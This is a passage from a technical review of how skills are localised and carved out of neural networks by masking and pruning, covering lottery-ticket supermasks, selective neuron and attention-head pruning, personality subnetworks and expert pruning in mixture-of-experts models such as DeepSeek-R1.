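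The proposed explanation is that many of the deleted weights were already moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero moves the network part of the way to its trained state. A stricter mask, which favoured large final weights that kept their original sign, raised the accuracy to about 80%.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the mask directly and left every weight at its random starting value. When they scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones, the network reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for training the weights in the usual way.

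Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. Their method gives every connection a score and uses only the connections with the highest scores in each layer. Training changes the scores but never the weights. Let $w_{uv}$ be the weight from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, and $s_{uv}$ its score. Let $Z_u$ be the output of the first neuron, $I_v$ the total input to the second, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. Ordinary training changes the weight:

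$$w_{uv} \leftarrow w_{uv} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u$$

The mask search changes the score:

$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv}$$

The two rules use the same error signal from the same training examples. The second just multiplies that signal by a connection's fixed weight, so the connection's score rises when its contribution would reduce the loss.

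With this method, a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet using 30% of its 69 million weights. ResNet-34, which has about as many weights as that subnetwork, reached the same accuracy after normal training. The random weights within each layer all had the same size and differed only in sign. With more typical random weights, accuracy was 68%. Training the full Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%, so the mask search worked on this harder task, but not as well as ordinary training.

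A network can also learn by selection without deleting connections. *Slot Machines* (2021) gave each connection a set of fixed random values and used a search to pick one. With just two values per connection, the network reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST.

### Why large random networks contain working ones

Removing some connections from a random network can approximate a trained weight. Suppose a trained network has a connection with a weight of 0.30, and a random network has four parallel connections in its place that carry the same input, with weights 0.52, -0.21, 0.77 and -0.48. Keeping only the first two gives 0.52 - 0.21 = 0.31, which is close to the target. Keeping other combinations of the four gives other totals.

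| Target weight | Mask | Sum of the kept weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.30 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.81 |
| -0.70 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | -0.69 |

The four random weights contain no information about any of these targets, so that information comes from the mask. The first two rows also show that more than one mask can work well, since the connections the first mask deletes approximate 0.30 as well as the ones it keeps.

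More connections allow better approximations. With $n$ weights there are $2^n$ possible masks, so each extra weight doubles the number of available sums and roughly halves the gaps between them. The number of weights needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore grows like $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which is roughly ten weights for an error of a thousandth and twenty for a millionth. Replacing every connection of a small network in this way approximates the whole network.

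*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that a large enough random network very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network, provided the smaller network's weights are bounded. One step of the proof shows that a wide two-layer network with some neurons deleted can approximate any other two-layer network that has the same first-layer weights. Later proofs use the subset-sum argument above to show that a much smaller random network is enough, one wider than the target network by only a logarithmic factor.

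These proofs show that a good mask exists, but not that anyone can find it efficiently. Ramanujan and colleagues found fairly good masks with a practical search. In their experiments, masks that kept 30% to 70% of the weights worked best, which they attribute to the number of possible masks being largest when half the weights remain.

### The control: search a randomised network

Searching for a mask is a form of learning. In a model with a billion weights, a search over individual weights involves a billion choices about whether to keep a weight, guided by examples of the task. If an engineer finds a mask that makes a general model write good Python and do little else, the search may have found a part of the model that already specialised in Python, or it may have assembled one.

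A suitable control is to run the same search on a randomised copy of the model with the same architecture, using the same examples, number of steps and fraction of kept weights. If the search works equally well on the copy, it created the skill, whereas if it works only on the real model, the model's training contributed something. Searches for circuits could also create the skills they appear to find, so they need the same control.

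Chen and colleagues ran a weaker version of this control on BERT. They kept the MNLI mask but replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones, and accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 82.6% to 61.0%. When they instead shuffled the pre-trained weights within each layer, which preserves the spread of values, accuracy was 70.1%. BERT's pre-training clearly mattered, but the mask had been chosen to suit the original weights. A full control would search for a new mask that suited the random ones.

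Even a model that passes the full control might have no separate Python part. The search could have assembled a subnetwork that writes Python from general features learned in training, such as ways of tracking brackets or names. A better comparison would be a model trained on everything except Python. If the same search produced an equally good subnetwork from that model, the first result would be little evidence of where the Python skill is located in the original model.

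Other methods test location more directly. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Pythia-410M, on particular domains, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same input and copied the outputs of selected attention heads and feed-forward networks from the fine-tuned model into the original. For biomedical questions, copying just five of these components recovered over 90% of the improvement in the probability the model assigned to correct answers. But when Asiaee trained small add-ons of equal size at different places in the model, the add-ons' performance depended on more than location. The parts that carry a skill are therefore not necessarily the best parts to train, which is another reason not to assume that a winning ticket shows where skills are.

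### Personality subnetworks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* that several winning tickets for different personalities coexist in one language model, a claim that needs this kind of control. They cite the lottery ticket hypothesis as motivation.

The basic method involves no gradient training. It runs the model on a small set of examples of one personality, typically 128, and records the average activity of each input to a layer. Each weight's score is its size multiplied by the average activity of its input. For every neuron, the method keeps the highest-scoring weights and deletes the rest, often 60% of the neuron's weights. A contrastive version compares two opposite personalities and favours the weights whose inputs differ most in activity between the two.

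The masks changed the models' behaviour. On a two-way test of power-seeking answers, Llama-2-13B scored 41.0% when the prompt asked for that personality, 56.5% with the best mask and 64.0% after fine-tuning. Random guessing would presumably score about 50%, so this effect is modest. On wealth-seeking, the best mask raised the score from 44.0% to 66.0%. Ye and colleagues also tried to produce the sixteen Myers–Briggs personality types, though they acknowledge that Myers–Briggs is not a validated psychological test. Their most successful setting produced the intended type 75% of the time.

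After applying a mask that changed the model's personality type, the researchers restored the deleted weights one layer at a time. Restoring part of an early layer moved the balance on one trait from 15–4 to 6–13, back towards the original model's type. This is good evidence that the deletions in that layer helped cause the change. It doesn't show that the new personality was already stored in the remaining weights, because restoring weights would have a similar effect if the mask had created that personality.

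Ye and colleagues compare their masks with prompting, retrieved examples and fine-tuning, but not with random masks or a randomised network. The randomised network would probably be too easy a test here. Their method scores weights once with a simple formula, which is a much weaker form of learning than training a mask and would almost certainly not get fluent English out of random weights. That failure would only show that the model learned its English in training, which nobody doubts. Masks of the same size made from neutral text, or from a random mixture of examples of the two opposite personalities, would be a more informative comparison. If those masks changed the model's answers just as much, the personality examples would not explain the change.

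The masks for opposite Myers–Briggs traits differed on average by only 0.75% to 1.34%, so the supposed subnetworks in each pair were nearly identical. In a model with 13 billion weights, that difference is still roughly a hundred million weights or more, which is plenty for the choice of weights to change the model's behavior. The masks also kept most of the model's general abilities, which suits a chatbot with a new personality but not a restricted model. In Llama-3-8B, scores fell at most from 37.8% to 36.2% on a broad test of academic knowledge and from 67.5% to 65.3% on a test of everyday reasoning.

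## How separable are skills in ordinary language models?

Deleting parts of a trained model and measuring the damage tests where it keeps a skill more directly than searching for a mask that performs well. If removing some neurons ruins a model's code but barely affects its English, those neurons mattered more for code. Researchers have tried this with neurons and attention heads in many ordinary language models, which were not trained to keep skills apart. Some results suggest that skills are neatly separated, while others suggest that they are thoroughly mixed.

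### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to write code from several families of language models. Their method, selective pruning, compares how active each neuron is on two datasets, one to forget ($D_f$) and one to retain ($D_r$). A neuron's importance on a dataset is usually its average activation, ignoring the sign. If $z_n(d)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on token $d$, then

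$$I(D,n)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z_n(d)|$$

The neuron's score is the ratio of its importance on the two datasets:

$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{I(D_f,n)}{I(D_r,n)+\epsilon}$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6, while one with 0.9 on both scores about 1. Pruning starts with the highest scores, so it removes the first neuron long before the second, even though the second is more active on code. The score takes little compute because it requires only a record of activations. But unlike the ablation score, it doesn't measure how the model performs without the neuron.

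In the main experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each step, because other components can take over from deleted ones. They took the code from GitHub and the general text from the Pile, a large mixed collection, after filtering out most of its code. They measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right.

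In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. A milder intervention reduced accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. The two abilities were therefore largely, but not fully, separable.

Some abilities were easier to separate than others. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, presumably because programming languages have much in common. In an image classifier, recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising everything else.

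How separable the skills were also depended on which parts the researchers deleted. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the drop on code and the drop on general text. An attention neuron here is one element of an attention head's output.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
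| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Deleting whole attention heads separated the abilities less well than deleting individual feed-forward or attention neurons. Feed-forward neurons were more specialised than attention neurons in every model except Pythia, which was also the only one of the four trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. They had expected the opposite, because a network trained to work with neurons missing might keep spare copies of its skills. Their explanation is tentative because the four models differ in other ways too.

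Carving requires the reverse, keeping code and removing general text. When the researchers tried this, the ranking of the methods changed. Average activation was no longer the best measure for feed-forward neurons, and some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than choosing at random. A method that removes a skill well may therefore not be the best one for isolating it.

The experiments do not show how thoroughly pruning removed the skill. Pochinkov and Schoots did not run a retraining test because of the cost, and they note that pruning might have removed the ability to handle text formatted as code rather than knowledge of programming.

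### Task-specific neurons in maths and code models

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, came closer to carving. They started with four Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already specialised, two for mathematics and two for code, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They recorded each feed-forward neuron's average activation on the target task and on two distractor tasks, which were answering questions about a passage and everyday conversation. The neuron's selectivity is the difference between these averages, divided by how much its activation varies across all prompts:

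$$S_n=\frac{\mu_{\text{target},n}-\mu_{\text{distractor},n}}{\sigma_n+\epsilon}$$

In this study, selective pruning meant removing the neurons with the lowest selectivity. For comparison, Siam and colleagues also pruned neurons at random, using two seeds, and tried reverse pruning, which removes the neurons with the highest selectivity.

The models were close to failure after reverse pruning removed about 5% of these neurons, and accuracy on the target task fell to zero at about 10%. Performance on the distractor tasks stayed relatively stable. This is good evidence that a small fraction of neurons matters much more for maths or code than for conversation.

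Selective pruning damaged the models gradually. The table shows the percentage of problems they solved. The maths models were tested on grade-school mathematics and the code models on short Python functions.

| Model | Intact | 20% pruned | 35% pruned | 35% pruned, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| Maths, 1.5B | 84.0 | 68.9 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Code, 7B | 85.4 | 65.9 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
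| Code, 1.5B | 62.8 | 32.9 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

Random pruning did worse than selective pruning in every model and at every level, so the neurons are not interchangeable. But even the least selective neurons were useful. Without them, the larger maths model lost more than a third of its accuracy, and almost all of its answers ended in a loop of repeated text, often after it had given the right result.

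Siam and colleagues attribute some of this loss to the way they score neurons. A neuron with an average activation of 0.5 on maths and 0.8 on the distractors can get the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is much more active on maths. Neurons that serve many tasks therefore look dispensable. Using a ratio has a similar weakness, because a neuron that is very active on everything scores no higher than one that is barely active on anything.

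Selective pruning also changed the models' answers on the distractor tasks more than random or reverse pruning did, which is what someone carving out a maths model would want. However, the researchers measured how similar the answers were to the intact model's, so a different but equally good answer would count as damage. They also excluded code from the maths models' distractors, and maths from the code models' distractors, because they expected the two skills to share structure. The study therefore shows that maths and code are partly separable from conversation, but not from each other. Models that Alibaba had already specialised may also have more specialised neurons than a general model.

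### Five attention heads out of a thousand

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller sets of important parts. In six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, they looked for the five attention heads that mattered most for a skill. One way to find them is to test each head individually, remove the most important, and repeat until five are gone. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, this takes 5,120 evaluations of the model.

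Compressed sensing needs far fewer, because it exploits the assumption that only a handful of heads matter. Bair and colleagues switched off a random few heads at once, recorded the model's accuracy, and repeated this 100 or 200 times with different heads. Let $y_i$ be the accuracy in run $i$, and let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if head $j$ was off in that run and 0 if it was on. They then estimated the effect $x_j$ of switching off each head by solving

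$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\;\frac{1}{2M}\left\lVert y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\right\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

Here $M$ is the number of runs and $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on. The first term makes the estimated effects fit the measurements. The second penalises the sum of the effects' sizes, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The skill seems to depend on the heads with the most negative effects. The method assumes that the effects of switching off several heads roughly add up.

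Switching off the five maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 78.5% to 37.8%, while its average on four general benchmarks fell by only one point. In Qwen2.5-7B, maths accuracy fell from 82.6% to 22.1%. Results for writing short Python programs varied more. Switching off five heads lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but from 36% to zero in Qwen2.5-14B. As a control, switching off five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points on maths and about 1 on Python. Setting the heads' outputs to their average values instead of zero gave similar results.

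Removing two heads caused most of the loss in maths performance. An earlier study of arithmetic in the same model found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This helps explain why removing so few heads has such a large effect. A model that cannot pick out the numbers will get the sum wrong, even if the rest of its mechanism for addition is intact.

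The evidence that the code heads are specific to code is weaker. On the four general benchmarks, the model chooses between given answers, while on the Python test it has to write a working program. A head that helps with any long, structured output could therefore look like a code head. This is less of a concern for maths, because disabling the same heads also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 60 points on simple arithmetic questions that need no long answer.

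Bair and colleagues also found heads that many skills depend on, and excluded them from the sets above. Switching off one of these universal heads, in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, lowered the model's scores by 81 points on maths, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. Given any Python problem, the model then wrote a function to test for prime numbers. Pochinkov and Schoots saw something similar in Llama 2 when they pruned neurons to reduce toxic text. Deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward and attention neurons worked well, but after a second round of the same size the model's score on a broad academic test dropped to zero. They suspected that the second round had deleted a few "critical neurons".

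The results most relevant to safety concern hazardous knowledge. Bair and colleagues ran their search on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best five heads for each subject lowered the score by only 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. Factual knowledge may not depend on a few heads the way arithmetic does.

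In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, a single head seemed to control all three subjects. Switching it off lowered their scores to about the level of guessing. It did the same to the score on the broad academic test but barely changed most other skills, so the researchers concluded that the head handles a style of question. An evaluator who used only the weapons benchmark might have thought the model had lost its dangerous knowledge, when it had perhaps lost only the ability to answer multiple-choice questions about facts.

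### Heads whose removal improves a task

Deleting heads can also make a model better at a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, tested three models with about 3 billion parameters on arithmetic, Python problems and two language benchmarks. For each model and task, they switched off each head in turn and selected the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried every combination of up to three of those ten, chose the best, and measured its effect on separate questions.

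Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, whose arithmetic score went from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on Python. The other nine gains were between 1.3 and 2.5 points, and some of these could be chance, since a gain of 1.6 points on the Python test is eight problems out of 500. The main comparison tests each altered model against its intact version on the chosen task, so it doesn't show what the deletions did to other skills.

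Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on a simplified attention model with three heads and two tasks. Both tasks include an input $U$, which is either 1 or -1. The right answer doesn't depend on $U$ in task A but includes the term $aU$ in task B, where $a$ is a fixed number. The model has to treat $U$ the same way in both tasks, so training settles on a compromise coefficient of $a/2$.

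Suppose $a$ is 2. The model uses a coefficient of 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on each task. Deleting the head that carries $U$ reduces the coefficient to 0, so the error on task A falls to 0 and the error on task B rises to 4. This works only if the head carries nothing else that task A needs. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights concentrates each of the model's three inputs in one randomly chosen head. The chance that neither of the other two inputs ends up in the same head as $U$ is $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$.

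The researchers say they have not shown that this mechanism explains the gains in real models. If it does, carving might improve a model's performance in the kept domain as well as its safety, because skills that share a network can interfere with one another.

### Entangled skills in parity networks

The evidence so far mostly suggests that skills are at least partly localised, but Michaud and colleagues got a different result when they tried to separate two skills that had no reason to overlap. They used the parity task again, this time with six atomic subtasks. One composite task combined the first three subtasks, and another combined the last three. Since no two subtasks read the same bits, a network could keep the two groups completely separate.

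A typical trained network was densely connected with no obvious structure, and some neurons had high ablation scores for tasks in both groups. The researchers pruned the neurons that mattered least to the first composite task, then trained the network on that task for 1,000 steps to recover performance. That is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery had to depend on the parts of the network that remained after pruning.

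Networks pruned as heavily as possible while still recovering 98% accuracy on the first composite task could often recover some performance on the second as well. The outcome depended strongly on the random seed. Pruning for the first task permanently removed the second in some networks but not in others. Separability therefore depends partly on how a particular network happened to train, and knowing that two skills are logically independent is not enough to predict whether a mask can separate them.

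Michaud and colleagues point out that ordinary training gives a network no incentive to keep a skill in one set of neurons. They added such an incentive by continuing to train on the first composite task with a group sparsity penalty, known as the group lasso:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron, along with its bias (a constant added to its input). The square root gives the overall size of the group, and the penalty adds up these sizes. Training then minimises

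$$L_N(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta)$$

where $L_N$ is the loss on the kept task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Taking the square root within each group is what encourages the network to use fewer neurons. Two neurons of size 1 have a total penalty of 2. One neuron with the same total squared weight has a size of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so concentrating the weights in it is cheaper. A neuron that does nothing for the kept task has no effect on $L_N$, so nothing opposes the penalty and its weights shrink towards zero.

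After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune the network more heavily without losing the first composite task, but they could no longer recover the second at any level of pruning. This suggests that the training had erased the second skill before they deleted any neurons. If so, the penalty narrowed the network more than the pruning did.

They also tried the penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, with Python as the domain to keep. It made the model easier to prune but slightly raised its loss on Python, and ordinary pruning followed by recovery training seemed more efficient overall. Since they tested Llama only on Python, it is unclear whether the penalty also removed other skills, as it had in the parity networks.

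### Random pruning as a control

If Llama-3.2-1B had one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, a method that kept the Python neurons should have a lasting advantage over random deletion. Michaud and colleagues compared the two by removing half of the feed-forward neurons and a fifth of the residual stream dimensions in each of two runs. In one run they removed those with the lowest estimated ablation scores, and in the other they chose at random.

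Pruning by score gave a better model than random pruning only at first. After 5,365 steps of recovery training, the model pruned by score had returned to the intact model's Python loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301. The researchers take this as a sign that the features relevant to Python are spread widely, or at least that their score can't find a separate set of Python neurons.

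The second possibility deserves some weight because the estimated scores were much more accurate for neurons than for dimensions of the residual stream. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the true ablation scores was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual stream dimensions, so pruning those dimensions by score may have been little better than pruning them at random. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might separate skills better than deleting the lowest-scoring parts.

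This result is compatible with selective pruning's advantage over random pruning in the Qwen models. Siam and colleagues compared the two straight after pruning, while the Llama comparison also covered recovery training. A score can identify neurons the model currently relies on, but with enough training the remaining neurons can perform almost as well. This makes it harder to argue that a pruned model is good at Python because its mask was chosen for Python.

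### Superposition

One reason for the overlap may be that networks have too few neurons. A feature is anything a network represents, such as an open bracket or the mention of a chemical. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Michaud and colleagues discuss, a network with more features than neurons represents each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and these patterns overlap.

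Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs three features. It can space them evenly, as directions 120 degrees apart.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Chemistry | -0.50 | 0.87 |
| Cookery | -0.50 | -0.87 |

This arrangement causes some interference, because text about chemistry also changes the activation of the neuron that represents brackets. This interference is tolerable if several features are rarely active at once.

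An engineer who wants to keep only brackets can delete neuron 2. Chemistry and cookery then look identical, at -0.50 on neuron 1, but the network can still detect that one of them is present. Keeping only chemistry is harder, because no choice of neurons keeps it and removes cookery, even though the network represents the two quite differently. Deleting neuron 1 leaves chemistry at 0.87 and cookery at -0.87, so both survive equally well, while deleting neuron 2 makes them impossible to tell apart.

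In larger networks, most features that interpretability researchers have identified are spread over many dimensions. Superposition might also help explain why Pythia was an exception in the selective pruning experiments. Pythia was trained without dropout, and Pochinkov and Schoots cite a finding that dropout suppresses superposition.

Overlap can have other causes. Michaud and colleagues mention that parts of a network may treat every direction alike, so that nothing favours aligning features with individual neurons or dimensions. This may better explain the overlap in the parity networks, which had only eight tasks to learn and so probably less need to crowd features together.

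### Necessary parts and shared parts

The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the parts a skill needs from the parts that are enough to produce it. If switching off five heads makes maths performance collapse, those heads are necessary for maths. But to carve out a working subnetwork, an engineer has to keep parts that are sufficient. Bair and colleagues describe the task-specific heads as "necessary, but not sufficient". In preliminary experiments, they kept those heads and switched off most of the others, and the models performed poorly.

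A made-up model with 1,000 components shows how both can hold. Python and chemistry use the same 590 components for jobs such as reading the prompt and keeping track of context. Each skill also uses 10 of its own.

Suppose Python and chemistry each need 600 of a model's components and share 590 of them. Deleting the 10 that only Python uses destroys the model's Python ability and leaves chemistry untouched, so the skills look perfectly separable. But a model with only those 10 components can't do anything, so a model carved out for Python has to keep all 600 that Python needs, including the 590 it shares with chemistry. That model might fail every chemistry test and yet need only a little training to pass them.

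Components of real models differ in how much they contribute to each skill, and nobody has measured how much of a whole model is shared between skills. But work on languages suggests that the shared part can be large. In *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-R on five languages at once. For each language, they then removed as many attention heads as possible while keeping 95% of the model's performance.

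Choenni and colleagues tested how specialised these subnetworks were by estimating which training examples most influenced each prediction. In most cases, using a language's own subnetwork increased the share of helpful examples that came from that language by 1 to 8 percentage points. Random subnetworks produced no such increase for German, the only language they were tested on, so the specialisation seems real. But it is small, and the subnetworks overlapped heavily. On one task, the English subnetwork contained every head in the German and Russian ones.

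How concentrated a skill looks also depends on what the test measures. In Asiaee's experiments, five components carried most of the fine-tuning gain on both biomedical questions and a broad academic test. On grade-school mathematics, five components carried only 34% of the gain, and sixteen carried 69%. Much of the improvement on the first two tests came from predicting the token that marks the end of an answer, which accounted for about 60% of the gain on the biomedical questions and 89% on the academic test. That token accounted for only 6% on mathematics, where the model has to write out a solution. So the most concentrated changes largely affected when the model stopped writing, while the changes that helped with multi-step problems were spread over more of the network.

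## Can domain experts be lifted out of mixture-of-experts models?

Mixture-of-experts models might be easier to carve than the models tested so far, because their feed-forward layers are already split into separate networks, called experts. If Python and chemistry used different experts, an engineer could keep one set and delete the other.

### How routing works

The router in each layer is usually a single matrix $W$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by a token's representation $x$ gives a score $r_i$ for each expert, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. It then runs only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, a set called $K$ here, and adds up their weighted outputs:

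$$p_i=\frac{\exp(r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j)},\qquad y=\sum_{i\in K}p_i\,E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and -1 for some token. The probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k=2$, the output is $0.64\,E_1(x)+0.24\,E_2(x)$. If an engineer deletes expert 1, the token goes to experts 2 and 3. The layer still produces an output, but part of it comes from expert 3, which would not normally have processed this token.

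Experts look like natural units to carve out because each has its own weights, and developers can log the router's choices to see which ones a domain uses. Deleting the others also saves a lot of memory, since a server normally has to hold every expert even if it rarely runs most of them.

However, routers are usually trained without subject labels. The router learns from the prediction loss, usually with an added penalty for overusing a few experts. Deleting experts also leaves the attention heads unchanged, along with any shared experts, which process every token.

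### Half of DeepSeek-R1's experts

The strongest evidence that experts can be lifted out comes from Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. They pruned DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, using a method called EASY-EP. The method scores every expert in a single pass over 25 example problems from the domain and the full model's own answers to them.

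The score combines two quantities. Let $g_{i,t}$ be the weight the router gives expert $i$ on token $t$, and $e_{i,t}$ the expert's output. The expert's importance for that token is the weight times the length of the output:

$$c_{i,t}=g_{i,t}\,\lVert e_{i,t}\rVert$$

An expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 1 scores 0.6, while one with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 4 scores 1.2. The second expert changes the result more, even though the router gives it less weight.

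The other quantity measures how much the routed experts matter for the token at all. If $h_t$ is the token's representation before their output is added and $\tilde h_t$ the representation afterwards, then

$$s_t=1-\cos(h_t,\tilde h_t),\qquad I_i=\sum_t c_{i,t}\,s_t$$

Tokens that the experts barely change add little to each expert's total, $I_i$. In each layer, EASY-EP keeps the experts with the highest totals and deletes the rest, with no recovery training.

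The version pruned for maths, with 128 experts per layer, scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, against 77.1% for the full model. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to less than one problem. Across eight benchmarks, with a version pruned for each domain, the average score fell only from 67.2% to 66.6%.

The choice of experts greatly affected the results. Keeping 128 experts at random averaged 17.4%, and choosing them by router weight alone averaged 56.5%. In the Llama experiments, random pruning caught up after recovery training, but Dong and colleagues did not test whether that would happen here.

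### What the maths version can still do

Dong and colleagues also tested versions pruned for one domain on other domains. Each pruned version has 128 experts per layer, and the table gives their scores in percent. The agent task involves operating a computer system.

| Version | Maths | Code | Science | Agent task | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
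| Pruned for maths | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Pruned for code | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Pruned for science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 75.9 | 57.5 |

The maths version is narrower than the full model but keeps much of its ability in other subjects. It kept almost three quarters of the full model's score on LiveCodeBench, the programming test, and half of its score on medical questions. The science version did better than the maths version on medicine and still solved most of the AIME maths problems.

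Dong and colleagues suggest that pruning removes some domain-specific experts but preserves "core reasoning experts" that the model uses for many subjects. In another experiment that fits this explanation, they deleted only the experts that ranked in the top 128 by router weight for maths but not for code or science. The AIME score fell from 77.1% to 67.3%, while the LiveCodeBench score rose slightly. The deleted experts mattered mostly for maths, but the model could still solve two thirds of the AIME problems without them.

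Half of the experts also seem to be enough for a general model, so removing the other half doesn't necessarily make a model narrow. When the researchers chose 128 experts per layer to serve six domains at once, DeepSeek-R1 kept over 90% of its average score. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a related model that isn't specialised in reasoning, averaged 54.9% with half of its experts and 54.1% with all of them.

The losses in the table are side effects of a method designed to save memory. Like the ablation score, EASY-EP's score does not measure anything outside the kept domain, so nobody chose to remove the agent ability or to keep much of the medical ability. The method has no setting an engineer could change to get the opposite result. *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly uneven losses after pruning half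 the experts of a smaller model for each of five subjects, with law among the worst affected.

It is also unclear whether the maths version lost knowledge of operating systems or the experts that handle the format of the agent task. The type of text used to select experts matters. When Dong and colleagues used ordinary mathematical text from pre-training data instead of problems with the model's answers, the AIME score was only 29.3%. The scores are also averages over single attempts, so repeated sampling might reveal more ability. The researchers did not retrain the pruned versions on the lost domains.

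### Do experts specialise by topic?

Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in. Dong and colleagues found that the 16 experts with the most router weight in each layer of DeepSeek-R1 were largely different for maths, code and science. Do, Le and Tran (2026) also argue in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* that experts specialise by topic. In each of ten models, they identified the expert most associated with the important words in maths questions and tripled its routing weight. Scores on a sample of maths questions rose in every model, by 3% to 45%. This suggests that those experts are useful for maths, but it doesn't show that they are useless for other tasks or that they could do maths without the other experts.

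In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much more sharing in three smaller models. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, into nine domains. In the layers they highlight, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received a large share of the routing weight, up to 70.5%, whatever the domain. Suppressing the committee in any one of three representative layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. In over a third of cases, the model gave no answer.

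These committees could be the core reasoning experts that Dong and colleagues have in mind, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers normally recorded routing only at each question's last token, and multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever their subject, which may exaggerate the overlap. They also acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare suppressing the committee with suppressing other experts.

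A different sceptical argument starts from the router's simplicity. For two tokens with representations $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference between their expert scores has an upper limit:

$$\lVert Wx_1-Wx_2\rVert\le\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

Tokens with similar representations must therefore get similar scores. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) derive a tighter version of this limit and conclude that specialisation comes from how a model represents text, not from the router. Experts look like topic specialists only where the representations are organised by topic.

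Text from different domains often activates the same experts. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost identical experts. The experts diverged once the model began writing its answer. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the model's loss on existing prompts by less than 10%, but raised its loss on generated answers substantially. A carved model could therefore perform well when tested on existing documents but fail when it has to write. This may help explain why EASY-EP worked better when it was given the model's answers as well as the maths problems. With the problems alone, its AIME score was 66.0%.

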